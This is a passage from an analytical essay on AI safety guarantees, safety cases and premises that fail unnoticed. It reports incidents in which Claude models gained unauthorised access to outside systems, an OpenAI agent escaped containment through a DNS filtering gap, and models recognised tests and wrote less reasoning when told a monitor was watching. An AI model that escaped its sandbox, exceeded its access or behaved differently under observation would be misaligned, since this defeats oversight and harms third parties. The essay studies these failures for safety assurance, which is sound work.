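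The power of this check depends on which feature of the records the engineer compares. If the prior had included every constant failure rate, the weight would have settled near 3%, and the total number of failures would have matched well. Suppose, though, that all 30 failures happened on three unusually cold days. Comparing the largest number of failures in one day would then show that the rate was not constant, even though the total matched. If the machine had never run in the cold, no feature of the records could have shown that the rate changes there.

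Engineers can also reduce the risk of excluding the true distribution by assuming less. In imprecise probability, they replace the single distribution with a set of distributions and report the lowest and highest probabilities within the set. For example, they might assume only that each run has a failure probability between 1% and 5%, which may change from run to run. This range includes the true rate of 3% without specifying it. But the engineers can now guarantee only that the failure rate is at most 5%, so they can no longer wrongly certify the machine for 2%.

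Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, extends this idea to agents that learn. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions and may describe only part of the world. The agent judges a plan by its worst expected result within each hypothesis and weights the hypotheses by a prior. The prior only has to give weight to some hypothesis that contains the true distribution, not to that distribution itself. Under suitable conditions, the agent can learn to do about as well as that hypothesis guarantees. The assumption that some hypothesis contains the true distribution is weaker than the ordinary Bayesian one, but it can still be false. If the machine's failure probability rises to 8% in a frost, the set from 1% to 5% excludes the true value, and a record without frost won't reveal the error.

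### People, society and narrower guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend using sets to model people. The world model can give a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must prove the plan safe for all of these behaviours. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

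A safety guarantee restricts a system more when its world model allows a wider range of behaviour. Suppose a car can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, and a pedestrian is standing 2 metres from its lane. If the model allows the pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 m/s, the pedestrian could reach the lane in 0.67 seconds. The car can stop in that time only if it is going no faster than 12 km/h. If the model allows only a walking speed of 1.5 m/s, the car can go at up to 24 km/h, but the premise is false if a child runs into the road.

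A critic can object that neither a detailed model nor a cautious one will work for a whole society. Most data about people are observational, so a detailed model could be wrong about the effects of new actions in ways that no record would reveal. A cautious model would have to allow for so many possible outcomes that hardly any plan would count as safe. People also change in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might get used to autonomous vehicles and become more aggressive around them.

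Evidence in Wang and colleagues' review supports this objection. They write that results from teams of cooperating robots do not establish that a world model adequately represents human intentions. They also found no evaluation method that covers the whole chain from a model's internal state, through its ranking of plans, to physical harm, timely intervention and recovery from a bad update.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

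The first answer works only if the stated uncertainty is right. The second seems weak, because a harmful plan needs an accurate model of only a few things, while a guarantee needs a model that covers every relevant harm. An accurate model inside an AI is also of little use to a verifier if nobody can read it. The third answer is correct, but it shows only that other approaches share the problem.

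A more convincing reply is that a guarantee can cover less. Dalrymple and colleagues list several modest targets, including computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted places, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. None of these needs a model of society. Proving that a synthesiser never makes a sequence on a given list requires premises about the machine and its software, while proving that it never makes anything harmful would also require a model of how molecules cause disease. The first guarantee is much easier to obtain, but it does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

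### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach, and its programme has moved towards narrower targets. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* originally described a £59 million programme to build, among other things, a common language and platform for maintaining formal world models and specifications and checking proofs. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 proposal, led the programme.

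The programme also planned to fund a team to develop the machine learning that the approach needs. ARIA (2025) cancelled the selection of this team shortly before applications closed, because it expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon without its help. The programme then put more effort into the platform. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, has since become programme director and published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. When ARIA announced the change of leadership, it said the programme would shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

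ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in real use are correct. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA accepts further applications while its funding call is open and reviews them every quarter.

Software suits the approach because the rules of a programming language already describe most of what a program can do. The remaining premises concern the users, the attackers and the machine that runs the program. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, rapidly reading one row of cells can change the data in a neighbouring row, and a proof about the program alone does not cover this. A proof that included the chip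 would need a premise about how strongly one row can disturb another. Engineers can test that premise in a laboratory, using inputs they choose.

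## AI assurance claims whose premises fail unnoticed

Laboratory tests can reduce an engineer's doubt about a premise, but some doubt usually remains, and it limits how much protection a proof can give. Let H be the event that a system causes harm, and let A be the event that all the premises of its guarantee hold. Then

*P(H) = P(H | A)·P(A) + P(H | not A)·P(not A).*

The guarantee limits P(H | A), the probability of harm if the premises hold. It places no limit on P(H | not A), which could be as high as 1. P(A) can't exceed 1 either, so

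*P(H) ≤ P(H | A) + P(not A).*

Suppose a proof limits the risk to one in a million, but an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a premise is false. The bound on the risk is then 5.0001%. Tightening the proof's limit to one in a billion would lower that bound by about 0.0001 percentage points, while halving the doubt about the premise would roughly halve the bound. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg applied this reasoning to physicists' arguments that the Large Hadron Collider could not destroy the Earth. They pointed out that when an argument gives a tiny probability of disaster, a flaw in the argument can easily be the larger risk.

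The 5% is an upper limit, and the real risk may be far lower. If only 1% of systems with a false premise cause harm, the risk is about one in 2,000, which is still 500 times the figure in the guarantee. The engineer would also need evidence for the 1% from outside the proof.

Doubt about a premise also doesn't average out over many uses. Suppose a guarantee limits the risk of an accident to one in a million per trip, and a fleet of identical cars makes a million trips. The expected number of accidents is at most 1 if the premises hold, but 10,000 if they are false and the risk is 1% per trip. If there is a 5% chance that the premises are false, the overall expectation is about 501 accidents, which is far from the expected number in either case.

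Doubts about separate premises add up. If each of twenty premises has a 0.5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be up to 10%, or 9.5% if they fail independently. Ruchkin and colleagues' monitors estimate such probabilities while a system runs, but for most premises the estimates come from judgement or from the record of similar systems.

### What a passed check adds

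Let d be the engineer's doubt before a check, π the check's power, and α the probability that the check raises an alarm although the premise is true. If the check passes, Bayes' rule gives

*new doubt = d(1 − π) / ( d(1 − π) + (1 − d)(1 − α) ).*

For an exact consistency test, the false-alarm rate α is zero, because data can't contradict true premises. If 100 of 1,000 systems have a false premise, d is 10%. A check with a power of 0.5 raises an alarm for 50 of those 100 and passes the other 50, along with the 900 sound systems, so 5.3% of the 950 systems that pass have a false premise. A check with no power passes all 1,000, and the doubt stays at 10%.

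| Power of the check | Doubt after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.11% |

The check would need a power of about 99.9991% to reduce the doubt to one in a million, the same level as the proof. If the check can raise false alarms, a pass reduces the doubt only when the check's power exceeds its false alarm rate. For the test that rejects at random 1% of the time, the two rates are equal, so a pass leaves the doubt at d.

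Repeating a check may help much less than it seems to. If a check has an independent 50% chance of detecting the false premise each time, ten passes reduce the doubt from 10% to about 0.01%. But a check also has a power of 0.5 if it always detects half of the possible faults and never detects the rest. In that case, the first pass lowers the doubt to 5.3% and the next nine don't lower it further. The dial at the start is an example of a fault that repetition can't detect, because after a reading of 1 at x = 0, no number of readings at x = 0.2 could have contradicted the slope limit.

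Engineers seldom know the power of a check, which is the probability that it detects a false premise. They can estimate it by breaking the premise on purpose, for example by adding a known error to a sensor, and counting how often the check raises an alarm. The estimate applies only to the kinds of fault they thought to add.

### How a false premise stays hidden

Often there are no data from the conditions in which the premise fails. An engineer who tests a model of a car's brakes only on dry roads may record ten thousand stops that all fit the model, even though it is badly wrong on ice.

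A premise can also be too loose for any record to contradict. If the noise bound is 0.4 above the largest actual error in the readings, the model's predictions can be wrong by 0.4 everywhere and still be consistent with every reading.

Other premises are true during the test but become false later. A company may find that an AI model can't carry out a cyberattack, and then somebody connects the same model to better tools. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give such improved tools as a reason to update safeguards even if the model has not changed.

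Sometimes the record leaves out the condition that matters, as when doctors did not write down which patients were frail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar problem in security tests of its Claude models. The company told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the real internet. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

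Anthropic had to work out afterwards which runs had been connected. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of connected runs, which the company found in August only because it was assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence of the scan's sensitivity, because a scan that detects just 70% of incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time.

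A system may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while it lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would have kept supporting the false premise that the cars were as clean on the road. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

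False premises can stay hidden for a long time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's second report about the risks of its models, the company disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. The company then revised its earlier rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

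### Bugs in verified software

Mathematical proof does not prevent such failures. In a 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and have to keep their data consistent. The developers had proved the core of each system correct with computer-checked proofs, but Fonseca and colleagues still found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

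Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the core to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the verified protocols. In one system, the proof assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but the connecting code used a network service that sometimes does. One of the verification tools could report that a proof had succeeded when the program checking it had crashed.

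These were research systems of the mid-2010s, so the number of bugs is a poor guide to verified software today. The location of the bugs is more informative. The proofs apparently held, and the errors were in their assumptions, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for that boundary, which automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed the tests after seeing the bugs, so the tests may catch a smaller share of new ones.

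### Safety cases and defeaters

Few claims about the safety of advanced AI rest mainly on a proof. Companies increasingly aim to support these claims with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument divides a broad claim, such as "this training run is safe enough", into narrower ones until each can be supported by a test, an inspection or a proof. It should also state its assumptions. A safety case can use a formal guarantee as evidence, but the rest of the case then has to argue that the guarantee's premises hold.

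Safety cases come from older industries. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a safety case for every offshore installation. But a safety case can rest on an unexamined premise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. They had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

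Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument in safety cases for advanced AI. The inability argument is that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. The control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had those capabilities, and the alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

All of these are empirical arguments, not mathematical guarantees. A proof would limit the probability of harm if the assumptions hold, but here that probability is another estimate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) will always behave as intended. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats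 safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings its own complexity.

A defeater is a reason why an argument may fail. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, who developed a method for building safety cases around defeaters, divided them into three types. Suppose a company claims that an agent cannot reach the internet, and its evidence is that a test program tried to connect and failed:

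- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, for example a log showing that an agent did reach a public website.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for example the discovery that the test ran on an old configuration of the network.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim, for example the observation that the test program tried only one of several possible routes.

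In this method, confidence grows as engineers find and eliminate defeaters. But eliminating the defeaters on a list doesn't show that the list was complete. In a silent failure, engineers either never listed the relevant defeater or dismissed it after a check that was unlikely to detect it.

### Keeping a safety case up to date

A safety case describes a system at one time, and its assumptions may fail later. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which link parts of the argument to data from the system's operation. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI. Engineers attach measurable indicators to the claims and set a limit for each. If an indicator crosses its limit, software identifies the claims that depend on it, and somebody has to review them.

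Stelling and colleagues use a related scheme of paired indicators. One measures the level of risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability, and the other measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the safeguard indicator must also reach its own. If it doesn't, the company should pause development or deployment. The company should also explain why the two thresholds together keep the remaining risk acceptable.

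An indicator's value depends on how well it can detect a false assumption. A count of blocked connections shows how often the filter stopped agents, but it omits connections that passed through an unknown gap. The count could fall to zero because every agent had stopped trying or because they had all found the gap.

Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which companies set out how they manage the largest risks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

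Several weaknesses make it hard to find out whether an assumption has failed. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so no observation would clearly contradict them. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. If a company publishes no log of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it relaxed a threshold because of new evidence or because a model was about to cross it.

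The scores show whether a document contains a commitment, but the company may act differently, and applying the criteria involves judgement. Vague wording also has legal consequences. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI relied on a control argument with two stated assumptions when training its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. On September 20, an agent practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot through a gap it found in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), the service that computers use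 to look up internet addresses.

The assumption about internet access was therefore false, while the one about monitoring held in this instance. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The agent had already tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. A safety test that used only the direct route would have passed, so the gap is an example of an undercutting defeater.

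The gap must have existed before the agent used it, and the filter gave no sign of it during that time. OpenAI discovered the failure through a check that did not depend on the filter. But one detected escape can't show what share of escape attempts monitoring would catch. Monitoring that caught only half of them would still have had an even chance of catching this one.

OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. 北京商报 reports that it also installed blocks at two independent layers and decided not to restart that run. The training had already penalised this kind of escape, so OpenAI planned a new run with more measures to keep the model on task. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed in offline environments on October 1, after 11 days.

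OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the revised arrangement. Frontier training has no live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The continual testing seems the most useful change for the safety case, because it looks for unknown gaps before a training run exposes them. The 35-second limit runs from the order to halt, so it doesn't shorten the time it takes to notice a problem. The new arrangement still depends on the assumption that environments meant to be offline are offline, which failed in Anthropic's security tests.

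### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk from automated research and development as low. The worry is that AI systems could help create their successors faster than people can assess them. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration as an early warning. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it below a factor of 2.

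ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, with models scoring so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer separate them. A low score on such a test had once supported the argument that a model lacked the ability in question. When every new model scores near the top, the test cannot show whether the latest one has crossed a higher threshold, so Anthropic had to rely more on estimates of the speed-up itself.

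METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a private version of the report and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true factor as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the figures in that version. The public wording was therefore more definite than the evidence justified.

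The data left METR's own estimate uncertain. Most of its team judged that by October, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. As with the slope limit and the noise bound on the dial, several combinations of premises are consistent with the data, and here they give results on both sides of the threshold.

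People outside Anthropic had even less evidence, because the data that could contradict the premise existed only inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models alone could be explained by a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Adding unreleased models made that explanation hard to defend and raised the estimated factor from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so other researchers can't repeat the check in full. Anthropic withheld it out of concern that the details could help other developers accelerate.

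METR questioned the August statement in its review but did not prove it false. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

METR's findings also show that a conclusion can hold even if a premise of the argument for it fails. If the July models had crossed the threshold, one premise of the August argument was wrong, yet METR still agreed that the risk was low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the previous report, had found that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low, but this finding also left open whether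 the conclusion was true.

### Models that suspect a test

Alignment arguments usually rely on tests in which a model could misbehave but doesn't, and on the assumption that it will behave the same way in ordinary use. Results that AISI published in December 2026 from its tests of new models weaken this assumption. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

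Suppose a model would do something seriously wrong in 1% of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspected a test, 1,000 test runs would be almost certain to reveal the fault. If it suspects a test in 96% of them, only about 40 runs can reveal the fault, and the chance that at least one does is 33%. An engineer who initially put the chance of such a fault at 10% would still put it at 6.9% after 1,000 runs without an incident.

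These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and even if it does, it may act no differently. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving consistently whether or not a situation looks like a test. An invariant model could recognise every test without making the results misleading.

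Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. The company used tools that read a model's internal states to look for transcripts in which Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice. It found this in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that the company published little about whether the influence made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell how far to discount a good result. If awareness mostly makes a model more careful, the tests make it look safer than it is. But a model that thinks nothing real is at stake might also take risks in a test that it would avoid elsewhere.

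A more direct approach is to change whether the model believes it is being observed and compare the results. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI did this with its agents, which wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. This shows that telling the agents about a monitor changes what they write, though not necessarily what they do.

The AISI results made good test results weaker evidence of how Mythos 5.2 behaves in use, though they did not falsify the assumption that it behaves the same way in both settings. cheema credits Anthropic with acknowledging that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but without an estimate of the effect, it is unclear how large the correction should be. AISI argues that tracking what agents do in actual use has become more important. Monitoring in use avoids the need to make a test look real, as the road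 measurements did for the diesel cars, but it assumes that a monitor would recognise misbehaviour when it occurred. AISI's researchers report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.
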